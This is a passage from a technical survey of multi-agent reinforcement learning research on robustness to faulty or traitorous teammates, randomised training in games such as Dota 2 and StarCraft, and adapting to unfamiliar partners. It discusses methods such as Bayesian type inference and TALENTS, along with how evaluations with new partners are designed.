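The improvement was larger with three Marines than with eight, perhaps because a small team has less spare capacity. But these results come from only three training runs per method. For VDN with three Marines, which had the largest percentage gain, the standard deviation without the Switcher was 3.14, more than the average. The choice of base method can matter as much as the training against faults. In the foraging game, VDN without the Switcher did as well as QMIX with it, even though the paper lists faults as twice as frequent in the VDN test.

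Mguni and colleagues also replaced the Switcher with random failures, and the agents did much worse. This supports the idea that the timing of failures matters, not just their number.

### Working out who is faulty

The warehouse robots did better by testing each other, but a team can also infer from a member's behaviour that it has failed. Suppose a robot is broken 20% of the time. A working robot makes an odd movement in 10% of cases and a broken one in 80%. After one odd movement, the probability that the robot is broken is

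(0.2 · 0.8) / (0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.1) = 67%

Carrying the crate would now lose 3.3 points on average, while carrying light boxes would earn 5.3. After a second odd movement, the probability rises to 94%.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, built this reasoning into a team's training. Each member has a hidden type, cooperative or faulty, that stays the same throughout a game. If θ is a possible assignment of types and H is what an agent has observed so far, the agent tries to maximise

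Σ_θ p(θ | H) · V_θ

where V_θ is the team's score if θ is correct and the faulty member does as much harm as possible. In practice, a network estimates p(θ | H), because the agents can't calculate it exactly during play. Earlier methods used the same probabilities throughout the game, so an agent had to guard against every teammate, including those that were clearly helping.

The SMAC test used four Marines against three, so a single traitor left three loyal Marines against three enemies. The researchers trained a worst-case traitor policy for each of the four positions in each of five training runs. Some ordinary teams followed the traitor, leaving one Marine to face all three enemies. The Bayesian team earned close to the maximum reward of 20, about as much as a version told who the traitor was. Averaged over all the disturbances tested, it scored 25.45% more than the earlier methods in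 SMAC, but only 5.88% more in a foraging game and 5.81% more in a toy game.

The Bayesian method assumes that each agent's type is fixed, so it should do less well when a fault can move between agents. Mguni and colleagues found that it did about as well as their own method when the same agent could fail in training and testing, but worse when the fault could move at any time.

### One kind of protection may not cover another

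Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that their team of agents also coped with false observations, although it had trained only against faulty actions. However, a later paper with the same lead author, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), cites the Bayesian method as one that remains vulnerable to disturbed observations.

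The 2025 paper covers 82,620 experiments with simulated robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. It distinguishes two qualities, either of which a team can have without the other: robustness is how well the team does during a disturbance, and resilience is how well it does afterwards, starting from the situation the disturbance left behind.

Teams that cooperated well without disturbances also tended to do well under mild ones, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more harmful. How well a team withstood faulty actions was a poor guide to how well it withstood faulty observations. Teams that coped with slight disturbances to every member didn't necessarily cope with a severe disturbance to just one. A designer who tests a team only with noisy sensors could therefore miss its dependence on a single member.

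How much a failure matters also depends on the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) tested teams of five simulated drones that collect data and may drop out during a mission. Changing the failure rate in testing had little effect on the drones' success rate or completion time, whichever failure rate they had trained with. This is probably because each drone could take over work from the others, unlike robots carrying a crate together.

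### What robustness costs when nobody fails

In the warehouse, the test lowers the score from 10 to 9 when both robots work. It raises the average score only if one robot is broken more than about 7% of the time. Training against constant sabotage can lower the score further, because agents may become too cautious to cooperate at all. Mguni and colleagues adjust the level of caution through the penalty c. Raising c leads to fewer failures in training and less caution.

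In tests, robust training often lowers a team's performance only slightly when every member works normally. The Bayesian team did about as well without a traitor as a team trained with ordinary MAPPO, and Zhao's agents still completed the button task when neither crashed. A robust policy can't beat the best possible policy when no member fails, but ordinary training rarely finds that best policy, so robust training may sacrifice little performance.

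Some changes involve a clear trade-off. When Matiisen and colleagues gave all three agents the same network, the agents did much worse with each other but better with scripted partners. But in the 2025 experiments, sharing a network often lowered scores both with and without disturbances. Li and colleagues still recommend it for teams of identical agents.

Choosing the best training settings for each task raised ordinary performance by 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3% on average. This suggests that designers can often improve all three together. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the settings by their combined score on the same three measures.

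## Chaotic games: unfamiliar line-ups, maps and starting positions

A team can also fail when all its members work normally but the game's conditions have changed. This section calls a game chaotic when it reaches situations that did not arise in training. The cause may be an unusual line-up, map, starting position or rule, or several fights breaking out at once.

Here, a game is chaotic if it is unlike the games the policy trained on, regardless of how wild it looks. OpenAI Five had constantly practised fights with ten heroes in one spot, so these were familiar to it even if they looked chaotic to a spectator. A quiet game in which invisible opponents attacked three lanes was probably much further from its training. This use of the term differs from the mathematical one, in which tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can predict the outcome.

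An obvious remedy is to vary the conditions during training. Whereas plain self-play keeps the conditions m fixed, randomised training draws new ones for each game and raises the average self-play score

Σ_m p(m) · J(a, a; m)

where p(m) is how often conditions m come up. Conditions that never come up have no effect on this sum, so a policy may play well or badly in them. Some people expect randomised training to teach general skills that carry over to such conditions. Others think it only widens the range of conditions the policy has practised.

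### OpenAI's one-against-one agent

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI trained an agent to play a version of Dota 2 with one hero on each side. OpenAI (2018) wrote that the first version of the agent, from March 2017, beat scripted bots but "got confused against humans". The researchers then randomised the health, speed, starting level and other properties of the units during training, and the agent began to beat people. Later, one test player kept beating it, but started to lose after the researchers increased the randomisation.

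In August 2017, the agent beat the professional player Dendi on stage at The International. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), it had also gone undefeated that week against many other top professionals.

The randomisation more likely helped by producing lopsided games than by making odd units familiar, since the people who played the agent used units with normal properties. Two copies of the same agent tend to stay about even, but a person may get ahead or fall behind early, and training with random health and levels includes many such positions. However, the agent also kept training while OpenAI made these changes. Without a comparison agent trained for as long under fixed conditions, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from randomisation.

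People still found ways to beat the agent. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* sorts the successful ones into three types:

- The player repeatedly lured the agent's creeps away as they appeared, until dozens of them were chasing the player around the map. Without its creeps, the agent's side eventually lost its tower.
- The player bought two items that gave a large speed advantage at the start, killed the agent quickly, and used that lead to kill it again.
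- A very skilled player killed the agent at level 1 by landing three to five hits of the same spell in a short time.

The speed trick is surprising, because training had randomised the units' speed. The two items may have created a bigger speed difference than the agent had practised with, or the agent may have learned to cope with a fast opponent but not with one who attacked so early. The trick with the creeps shows a different limit of this randomisation. Changing units' health and speed doesn't create a crowd of creeps chasing one hero across the map, because that only happens when a player behaves in a way that causes it.

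### What OpenAI randomised for Five

Five's training used the same randomisations and added more. Berner and colleagues list the main ones, apart from the lane assignments described earlier.

| Condition | In training games | In matches against people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level, gold, armour, speed and similar properties | Random changes around the normal values | Normal values |
| Heroes on each team | Drawn at random from the pool | Usually chosen before the match |
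| Items Five buys | A standard list with random additions, removals and swaps | The standard list |
| Health of the monster Roshan | Anywhere from zero to full | Full |

The random items were meant to vary what Five's opponents carried as much as what Five carried. People buy many different items, and Five would never have faced most of them if it had trained against copies of itself that all followed one list. Berner and colleagues acknowledge a drawback. A randomly equipped team is usually weaker than one with carefully chosen items, so Five mostly practised against unusual items when its opponents were badly equipped.

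Randomising Roshan's health also helped the agents learn a useful tactic for ordinary games that they might never have found under ordinary conditions. Early in training, the heroes were too weak to kill Roshan, so they learned to stay away. By the time they were strong enough, they no longer tried. When Roshan had very little health, even weak heroes had a chance to discover that killing it was worthwhile.

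Dota 2's rules also changed during the project, because its publisher regularly releases new versions. OpenAI kept the existing weights and continued training them on each new version. It switched to the version used against OG eight days before the match, so Five's victory is not evidence that it could play well under rules it had never practised.

### Adding more heroes

Changing the line-up affects a game of Dota 2 more than changing a hero's starting gold, because each hero has its own abilities. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports that in June 2018, OpenAI Five could play only with the same five heroes on both sides. OpenAI raised the pool to 18 heroes for a public match in August. The final version used 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

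Seventeen heroes can form 4,900,896 pairings of two five-hero teams, so random selection gave Five a great variety of line-ups, although all came from the same small set of heroes.

Berner and colleagues also tested larger pools in short training runs. They measured the speedup, which is the amount of training the standard run needs to reach a given rating, divided by the amount the new run needs. With 80 heroes, the speedup was about 0.8 relative to the 17-hero pool. They describe this as training about 20% more slowly. (Strictly, a speedup of 0.8 means 25% more training to reach the same rating.)

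This is a small slowdown for so many extra heroes, but the experiment covers only early training, and Berner and colleagues say the slowdown could get worse later. The test games also used only five heroes, all of which every run had practised with. The result therefore shows how much the extra heroes slowed progress with those five, but not how well the agents played the other 75 or how they would have handled a hero missing from training.

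OpenAI had less success adding heroes to the full system. Going from 5 to 18 heroes had barely slowed training, according to OpenAI, so the team expected to add more easily. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, Five played the new ones at a rating of about 5,000, around the 95th percentile of players. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI hadn't established why, but its possible explanations included a network that was too small and a need for better matchmaking with the larger pool of heroes.

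### The line-up chosen by the audience

On 5 August 2018, Five played three games against a team of very strong players, four of them former professionals. Five chose its own heroes for the first two games. For the third, OpenAI let the audience choose, and they deliberately picked a bad line-up.

By then, Five's network also estimated its chance of winning. To choose heroes, OpenAI created an artificial first moment for each of about 11 million possible pairings of teams and read off the network's estimate. A search program then used these estimates to pick heroes in turn with the opponents. OpenAI (2018) reports the estimates and results:

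| Game | Who chose Five's heroes | Estimated chance of winning at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five | 95% | Won in about 22 minutes |
| 2 | Five | 76.2% | Won in about 25 minutes |
| 3 | The audience | 2.9% | Lost in about 36 minutes |

During the third game, the estimate rose to 17% at one point before Five lost.

This defeat is better evidence that the line-up was weak than that Five couldn't handle an unfamiliar one. Five had trained with random line-ups, including many bad ones, and its network rated this one as very weak before anyone had moved. KataGo, by contrast, predicted with confidence that it would win until just before it lost its stones. A copy of Five would probably have lost with these heroes too.

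Berner and colleagues warn that the network's predictions, such as the 2.9%, are not calibrated probabilities, so Five wouldn't necessarily win 3 in 100 games that began with an estimate of 3%. The network learned to make these predictions from games between copies of Five. In the first game, it gave Five a 95% chance of winning, while human observers thought the line-ups were about even. Five's line-up may have been better than the observers thought, or its heroes may have been unusually good when Five played them.

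A fairer test would have both teams play the same weak line-up, or play each match-up twice and swap sides. Five later won three games closer to this. In two of them, played in January 2019, both teams had the same heroes. Berner and colleagues list the third, played against the professional team Alliance in February, as "reverse drafted", which presumably means that each team played the heroes the other had chosen. These are only three games, all with heroes from the training pool, but they suggest that Five didn't depend on having a better line-up.

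### Winning with a memorised schedule

Without random line-ups and starting positions, an agent may not need to observe what happens in the game. In the original StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each map always has the same units in the same starting positions. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested how much agents on these maps need to observe.

The researchers trained agents with open-loop policies, which receive only the agent's identification number and the current time step. Such a policy can't respond to an enemy's position or a teammate's death, so it can only follow a schedule, such as moving left at step 5 and firing at step 9. If a game always starts the same way and the same actions always have the same effects, the best schedule does as well as any policy that observes the game.

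On four maps, including 2s3z, agents trained with MAPPO did as well with a schedule as with full observations. On several others they did worse but still won often. MAPPO, QMIX or both learned a good schedule on 10 of the 14 maps. The agents still had some information about enemies, because they could see which actions were available at each step, and a unit can attack an enemy only when that enemy is within range.

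When Lin and colleagues took over a single Stalker on the 2s3z map, the team began to lose almost every battle. The agents could observe the battle, but they had little reason to learn on this map how to respond when a battle went differently than usual. That may have contributed to the defeats, along with the loss of a useful unit.

Ellis and colleagues then created SMACv2, in which every battle starts differently. The program draws each unit at random from three types. It either places the two armies as mirror images on opposite sides of the map or puts the agents in the middle with enemies around them. It also gives each unit type its true sight and attack ranges instead of using the same ranges for all.

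The researchers trained four standard methods on these new maps for 10 million steps each, with three random seeds. Such methods had won nearly every game on most of the original maps. On the new ones, they won only about half their games when the armies were equal in size and very few when the enemy had extra units, especially with 20 agents against 23 enemies. Agents that followed a schedule failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps. Further tests indicated that random unit types and random starting positions both made the task harder.

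The drop in scores shows that learning to fight from many starting positions is harder than learning a single battle. Some of the new battles may also be harder for any team to win, for example when enemies surround the agents at the start. Because the researchers trained new teams on SMACv2, the drop doesn't show what happens when a team trained on a fixed map moves to a random one.

SMACv2 also does not test conditions outside the training range. It generates training and test battles using the same probabilities. Five units of three types can form only 21 armies, and agents probably met most or all of them during training. The exact starting positions are new, so a memorised schedule of actions would not work, but the test includes nothing as unfamiliar as a new type of unit.

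### Honor of Kings Arena

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Honor of Kings Arena*, tested policies with heroes the policies had never trained with. Honor of Kings is similar to Dota 2, but their version has one hero on each side. There are 20 heroes, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 possible match-ups. The opponent was a scripted program at the game's Gold level, which the researchers treat as an entry level for people.

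A policy trained to control the hero Diaochan against another Diaochan won 90% of its games in that match-up. It then played 98 games in each new match-up, controlling either Diaochan against other heroes or other heroes against Diaochan. Its win rate dropped sharply in many match-ups of both kinds.

A policy fails in different ways when its opponent changes and when its own hero changes. Against an unfamiliar opponent, its actions still have the same effects as in training, but it has not learned how to respond to the opponent's abilities. When its own hero changes, the same button triggers a different skill, and practice against new opponents would not prepare the policy for that.

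The researchers next trained on five match-ups instead of one and tested on all 20. They also tried distillation, which here meant training one network to copy five others, one for each match-up. They report that both methods improved performance in every test, but also that the win rate stayed at zero when the new hero was Peiqinhu or Shangguanwaner, so performance can't have improved in every test. Neither hero was among the five used in training, whereas Buzhihuowu, one of the heroes with a reported win rate of nearly 100%, was.

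The choice of training hero also affected how well policies transferred. When the single-match-up experiment was repeated with five different heroes, policies trained with Luna or Buzhihuowu coped better with new opponents than the others. Only the policy trained with Buzhihuowu was also better at controlling new heroes. Results from a single training match-up can therefore give a misleading impression of how well a method transfers.

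These results are limited as evidence about self-play in two ways. Wei and colleagues describe the policy as training against the scripted program, not against a copy of itself. And a win rate of zero doesn't prove that unfamiliarity was the cause, because Diaochan may be at a disadvantage against some heroes. Training a policy for each of those match-ups would have shown what win rate was achievable.

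Another experiment kept the heroes the same and changed only the opponent's policy. Agent A trained against the scripted program and beat it in 91% of games. Agent B trained only against a frozen copy of A and beat A every time, but its results against the scripted program were far less consistent, with an average win rate of 81% and a standard deviation of 25 points.

Policies trained without self-play can also transfer badly. In *Hokoff*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained policies from recorded games of Honor of Kings, including a version with three heroes on each side. Some of the recordings used randomly chosen heroes. They conclude that current methods for learning from recordings fall short when they have to generalise or handle several tasks with one policy.

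### General skill or a wider range

A small example shows why both views of randomisation can be right. Suppose a hero must choose between running to its tower and fighting, and the enemy's speed is 300 in every training game. The hero can learn to run whenever the enemy is more than a certain distance away. If the enemy's speed varies between 250 and 350 during training, that rule sometimes fails, and the policy has to learn a better one.

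A policy trained at randomised speeds between 250 and 350 might learn to compare the time the enemy needs to catch the hero with the time the hero needs to reach the tower, which works at any speed, including 450. Or it might learn a separate safe distance for each training speed, which works just as well in training but may be badly wrong at 450. Randomisation eliminates rules that work at only one speed, but it doesn't favour the general rule over the set of separate distances, because both earn the same reward.

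Only tests outside the training range can settle which of these a network learns, and few of the experiments above include them. SMACv2 and the 80-hero experiment both tested agents on conditions they had practised. In Honor of Kings, practice with five match-ups apparently helped with some of the other fifteen, which a collection of separate, narrow solutions wouldn't explain. But the zeros show that what the policy learned didn't carry over to every hero.

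The one-against-one Dota agent is harder to classify. It improved against people without training against them, which could reflect either a general skill or practice in similar conditions. The second explanation works if people beat the early version by creating lopsided positions, and the random health and levels in training created similar ones. The tricks that still beat the later version fit this explanation, particularly the crowd of creeps, which changing the units' properties would not have produced in training.

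The cooperative experiments described at the start also had mixed results. Training on varied layouts helped agents work with new partners in Jha and colleagues' kitchens, but varied goal locations were not enough in Zhang and colleagues' task. A designer who expects both the conditions and the partners to change would be wise to vary both during training.

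## Adapting to strangers during play

Most methods described so far look for one way of playing that suits as many strangers as possible. An agent can also work out whom it is playing with and change its play accordingly.

In the game with two actions, a and b, two players score a point whenever they choose the same one. If half of all partners always choose a and the rest always choose b, an agent that ignores its partner averages 5 points over ten rounds. An agent that guesses in the first round and then copies its partner's last choice averages 9.5.

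A policy with frozen weights can still adapt during play if it has a memory of the game so far. OpenAI Five had such a memory, so freezing its weights didn't by itself prevent it from adapting within a game. But if the memory starts empty in each game, the policy can't use what it learned from a defeat in the next game.

Adapting can also go wrong when the partner adapts too. If two copying agents start with different actions, each switches to the other's last action, so they mismatch every round and never score. They would do better if each switched only half the time after a mismatch.

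### Ad hoc teamwork

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) credits Bowling and McCracken with introducing the idea in 2005 and Peter Stone and colleagues with formally defining it in 2010. The agent should work efficiently and robustly with unknown teammates on a task they can all contribute to.

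Zero-shot coordination, as *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) describes it, is narrower. The agent has one teammate, both know the task, and the agent can assume that its teammate has also found an optimal way to do it. In a related problem, few-shot teamwork, the teams can practise together before the evaluation.

Researchers don't use the terms "ad hoc teamwork" and "zero-shot coordination" consistently. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) treats zero-shot coordination as the branch of ad hoc teamwork that uses reinforcement learning, and notes that its exact formulation is disputed.

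### Two styles and three actions

*Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) describes two common approaches to ad hoc teamwork. One compares the current situation with past experience to find the best action. The other, type inference, assumes that the teammate is one of several known types and estimates which one from the teammate's actions. This is the same kind of calculation used to identify the broken warehouse robot.

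Suppose an agent cooks with a partner who is either a loader, who mostly carries onions to the pots, or a server, who mostly delivers soup. Each time it is free, a loader picks up an onion 80% of the time and a dish 20%, while a server picks up an onion 30% of the time and a dish 70%. The agent can respond in three ways, and the invented numbers below are soups per game.

| Agent's response | With a loader | With a server |
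|---|---|---|
| Serve | 6 | 2 |
| Load | 3 | 5 |
| Do some of both | 4.5 | 4.5 |

At first the agent considers both types equally likely. If the partner picks up an onion, the probability of a loader becomes

(0.5 · 0.8) / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.3) = 73%

The agent repeats this after each action, using the latest probability in place of 0.5. It then chooses the response with the highest expected score.

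| Partner's action | Probability of a loader | Serve | Load | Some of both | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Some of both |
| Onion | 73% | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Serve |
| Onion | 88% | 5.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 | Serve |
| Dish | 67% | 4.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | Serve |

The dish makes the agent less sure, but serving is still slightly better than doing some of both.

This works well only if the real partner resembles one of the types. *Few-Shot Teamwork* (2022) points out that such methods typically assume a known distribution of types. Suppose the partner is neither a loader nor a server and picks up onions and dishes equally often. After 50 pickups of each, the agent puts the odds that the partner is a server at about 800,000 to 1. The calculation compares only the types on the list, so more evidence makes the agent more confident in a wrong answer.

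### Learning to infer without being told to

An agent can form a belief about its partner without an explicit list of types. A recurrent network passes a set of numbers from each step to the next and updates them with every new observation, and these numbers can come to represent the belief. In the kitchen, the network could learn to raise one number when the partner handles an onion, lower it when the partner handles a dish, and serve when the number is high. Reinforcement learning can teach this by rewarding only soup deliveries, because a network that keeps track of the partner delivers more soup.

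But that is only true if the training partners differ. If every partner is a loader, the agent does best by serving from the start, and remembering what the partner picked up earns no extra reward. The network therefore doesn't learn to base its choice of job on its memory. When it later meets a server, its memory contains the relevant observations, but it hasn't learned to use them. Plain self-play has this problem because the partner is always the current copy of the agent.

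Training with varied partners rewards an agent for working out what type of partner it has, but doesn't guarantee that the network will learn to do so. In a task with two jobs, the agent may settle for doing some of each, which is already better than committing to the wrong one. Identifying the partner's type also helps only if the agent does it early enough to benefit.

### TALENTS

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduced TALENTS, a method that learns partner types from recorded games instead of having a designer list them. The researchers used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders.

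One method starts with recordings of 500 to 700 games between agents from a varied population. A pair of networks called a variational autoencoder trains on these recordings. One network compresses 50 steps of a player's behaviour into eight numbers, and the other uses those numbers and the current situation to predict the player's next 50 actions. Players who behave alike get similar numbers, so a standard clustering program could sort them into groups by style of play. It found 11 groups in one of the game's kitchens.

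The second network can also play the game by taking the actions it predicts for a given style, and the researchers used it to produce training partners. In each game, they told the new agent its partner's style so that it could learn a separate response to each style.

With a stranger, nobody tells the agent the style. It starts with equal weights on all K styles. After each action by the partner, it multiplies each style's weight w by p^η, where p is the probability that the style gave to that action, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then mixes in a small equal share for every style:

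new w = (1 − α)w + α/K

The agent plays its response to the style with the highest weight. With η = 1 and α = 0, the calculation would be the same as in the example above. The researchers used η = 0.2 and α = 0.4, so with 11 styles no weight can fall below 3.6%.

The equal share matters when a partner changes style. In the example above, suppose the partner picks up 20 onions in a row and then picks up only dishes. An agent using the ordinary calculation needs to see 16 dishes picked up before it rates the partner as more likely a server than a loader. With the TALENTS settings, it needs to see only two. But two unusual actions from a loader can also lead the agent to mistake it for a server.

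To test this, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had different preferences. They compared TALENTS with a version that lacked the equal share. That version failed to recognise the new partner and scored less in the second half.

The researchers also tested TALENTS with 12 agents that were kept out of training and had various preferences about which jobs to do. The table gives average scores for agents whose training partners also had such preferences. GAMMA uses a similar model to produce partners but doesn't sort them into styles. The best-response baseline trains directly with the population.

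| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best-response baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

The baseline was the best method in Forced Coordination and about as good as TALENTS in Ring. The researchers suggest that exploring many styles wastes training in Forced Coordination, because an agent there can earn very little with an unskilled partner. When the training partners came from Fictitious Co-Play instead, TALENTS still had the highest average in the other three kitchens, but its lead over GAMMA was clearly larger than the margin of error only in Ring.

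In a preliminary comparison across the kitchens, TALENTS averaged 606, and E3T, the simpler method based on partly random copies, averaged 549. The margins of error were 28 and 25, so the difference may be due to chance. Another method, PACE, rewards an agent for actions that help it identify its partner. It averaged 313, probably because it adapts over several games and couldn't identify its partner quickly enough within one.

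### TALENTS with people

The researchers recruited 119 people online and assigned each to one of three kitchens. Everyone played a four-minute game with each of the three agents, in random order. The agents acted no faster than people do.

Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents (p < 0.05 for both). People also rated TALENTS as a more fluent teammate than the best-response baseline and trusted it more. The researchers write that TALENTS also beat GAMMA in the ratings, but they give detailed fluency and trust results only for the comparison with the baseline. They removed inactive players and careless answers before the analysis, which left about 86 people's scores and 64 people's ratings, judging by the published statistics.

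Because GAMMA and TALENTS create partners in much the same way, TALENTS's higher score is fairly good evidence that recognising a partner's style helps when playing with people. The evidence would be stronger if people had also played with a version of TALENTS that couldn't update its belief about its partner's style. That comparison might have shown how much of the gain came from adapting during the game and how much from better training.

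Over a long game, the method's average loss is mathematically guaranteed to approach that of the best sequence of known styles, provided the partner doesn't change style too often. The researchers take this to mean that with a new partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the most similar style it knows. But this loss measures errors in predicting the partner's actions, not missed deliveries, so an agent could predict a stranger almost as well as possible and still respond badly. The researchers also acknowledge that TALENTS can only adapt properly to partners who behave somewhat like those in its training data.

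### Language models as teammates

A large language model is a network trained on huge amounts of text, including a great deal about how people divide work, so it might recognise what a stranger is doing without any practice in the game. ProAgent, introduced in 2024, gives a language model a written description of the kitchen and the partner's actions. The model infers what the partner intends and plans its own next action. ProAgent is slow because it needs a new answer from the model before every action.

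In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model, GPT-4o, write the policy in advance as two sets of if–then rules. One set predicts the partner's next job and the other chooses the agent's. A program runs the rules in the game with one partner, then GPT-4o reads a record of the game and suggests a change to a faulty rule. The new version replaces the old one if it scores at least as well. After ten rounds, the rules run as ordinary code.

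In Cramped Room, for example, the first version could pick up a dish too early, while preparing the pot was still useful. Correcting the rule behind this and two others raised the average score from 160 to 187.

The researchers tested the rules with six kinds of partner: agents trained by self-play, by Fictitious Co-Play and by three other population methods, and an imitator of human play. When testing each set of rules, they left out the partner used to write it. The table averages the scores for the two starting positions.

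| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | ProAgent | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 156 | 173 | 170 | 181 |
| Coordination Ring | 116 | 137 | 147 | 164 |
| Counter Circuit | 33 | 40 | 107 | 117 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 171 | 156 | 243 | 257 |
| Forced Coordination | 21 | 38 | 45 | 49 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 35.4% improvement over the average of all the methods they compared, but that average includes some weak methods. The improvement over ProAgent is about 8%. The rules' main advantage is speed. They reduced the time per decision by 97.1% compared with the average of ProAgent and CausalPlan, another method that consults a language model during play.

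It is less clear how much the rules adapt to a particular partner. They use what the partner is holding and the last job it did or seemed to be doing. For example, if the partner has an onion, they predict that it will put the onion in a pot. The rules don't take into account a partner's style over many actions, so they respond the same way to two strangers who have just done the same thing in the same situation, even if the two played very differently until then.

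The researchers also tested versions with less prediction. With the AI partners, rules written without predicting the partner averaged 145 across all kitchens and positions. The average rose to 155 when the model wrote predictions first but the agent's rules didn't use them during play. The full version, which acts on its predictions, averaged 154, and in 6 of 10 settings it did worse than the version that didn't use them. Writing predictions first evidently helped the model write better rules, but acting on the predictions didn't help with these partners.

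The full version apparently worked best with people too. Twenty volunteers, almost all new to Overcooked, played with the agents, and the full version had the highest average in all five kitchens, though few people played in each kitchen and some of the differences weren't significant. A possible reason for the result is that people carry onions to pots for reasons a language model would predict, whereas trained agents often do things that make sense only with their original partners. ProAgent was too slow to take part.

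These results also come from an older language model and from a game where the players can't talk. *The Collaboration Gap* pairs language models that haven't trained together or agreed on how to communicate, and lets them coordinate in ordinary language. An agent can then ask about its partner's style instead of having to infer it from a few actions.

### The proposed match against T1

A much more ambitious test of a language model in a team game has yet to produce any evidence. According to Sheep Esports, Elon Musk announced on 25 November 2025 that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, would play the best human team at League of Legends, a game much like Dota 2, in 2026. T1, the reigning world champions, accepted the challenge.

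In the proposed match, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, Grok would have to watch the game through a camera pointed at a monitor and could not react or click faster than a professional. The match had no date as of April 2026 and does not appear to have taken place by November 2026. That month, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, Musk was still predicting what Grok 5 would be able to do in two or three months.

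### Mistakes while learning about a partner

An adaptive agent will sometimes misread its partner, especially early on. In the invented kitchen, suppose the agent watches three of its partner's actions and then decides whether the partner is a loader or a server. A server picks up onions in at least two of the three actions 22% of the time, and the agent then mistakes it for a loader. The agent mistakes a loader for a server 10% of the time.

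| Partner | Agent that commits after three actions | Agent that always does some of both |
|---|---|---|
| Loader | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Server | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Average | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Adapting raises the average by about half a soup, but servers would be slightly better off with the agent that treats everyone the same. Waiting for more evidence before adapting could reduce the agent's mistakes, but would leave less of the game in which to benefit. If the game is a single decision, as when two robots must swerve to avoid a collision, the agent has nothing to observe beforehand, so only a good fixed policy can help.

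The agent can also learn faster by testing its partner, as the warehouse robots did. If a test loses the agent c points and the information gains it g points in each of the n remaining rounds, testing is worthwhile when n · g is greater than c. A test that is worthwhile at the start of a long game can therefore be wasteful near the end.

### Opponents who pretend

An opponent has a reason to mislead the agent, while a teammate who shares its reward usually doesn't. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player counts the opponent's past choices and always plays the hand that beats the most common one. This wins against someone who favours rock. But an opponent who knows the rule can keep the same count, predict the player's next hand and win nearly every round. Adapting makes this player exploitable, since a player who chooses at random can't lose on average.

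Someone who doesn't know the exact rule can still set a trap by playing rock ten times and then switching to scissors. The trap gains little here, because the rounds of rock lose about nine points and the next ten rounds of scissors win back only ten. It gains more when the later rounds matter more. In Dota 2, for example, a team could lose a few small fights in a predictable way and then do something different in the fight that decides the game.

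An agent that updates its belief quickly, as TALENTS does, recovers sooner after the switch than one that updates slowly, but an opponent can also mislead it with just a few actions. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can limit its losses from being misled by departing only slightly from equilibrium play to exploit what it thinks it has learned. It then wins less from opponents it has read correctly.

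## How tests with unfamiliar players are built and what their scores mean

An agent's test results with unfamiliar players can depend on where those players come from. Researchers can use agents from other runs of the same training method (cross-play), players kept out of training (held-out players), networks that imitate people (human proxies), or members of the public.

All of these tests measure how an agent does with the players the evaluator picked. Finding the worst possible opponent requires an adversarial search.

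### Cross-play and held-out players

Cross-play is easy to set up because it only requires running the same training several times. But the partners then share the habits that training method produces. The Rainbow agents in Hanabi learned nearly the same strategy in every run, so a high cross-play score among them would not have been evidence that they could play with anyone else.

So when Kang and colleagues tested state blocking, they also paired each method's agents with partners trained by other methods. Most of the earlier methods scored much lower with these partners than in ordinary cross-play, while state blocking still scored well.

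Held-out scores can also mislead, because some partners are harder to play with than others. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) studied a game in which two players land a spacecraft. One controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone. They trained some agents with partners that had human-like limits, such as slow reactions and an inability to notice small changes in speed or tilt. They trained others with a varied population, with Fictitious Co-Play partners, or with a single partner that learned alongside them.

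They trained ten agents per method and tested each with 15 partners of each kind. The agents had never played with these partners before, except for one of the 15 in the last row's "same kind" column.

| Partners used in training | Score with the same kind | Score with the three other kinds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners with human-like limits | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |
| Varied population | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
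| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
| One partner learning alongside | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 |

Every agent did worst with the partners that had human-like limits. Those partners lower the "same kind" score in the top row and the "other kinds" score in the other three rows, which helps explain why only the agents in the top row seem to do better with unfamiliar kinds of partner.

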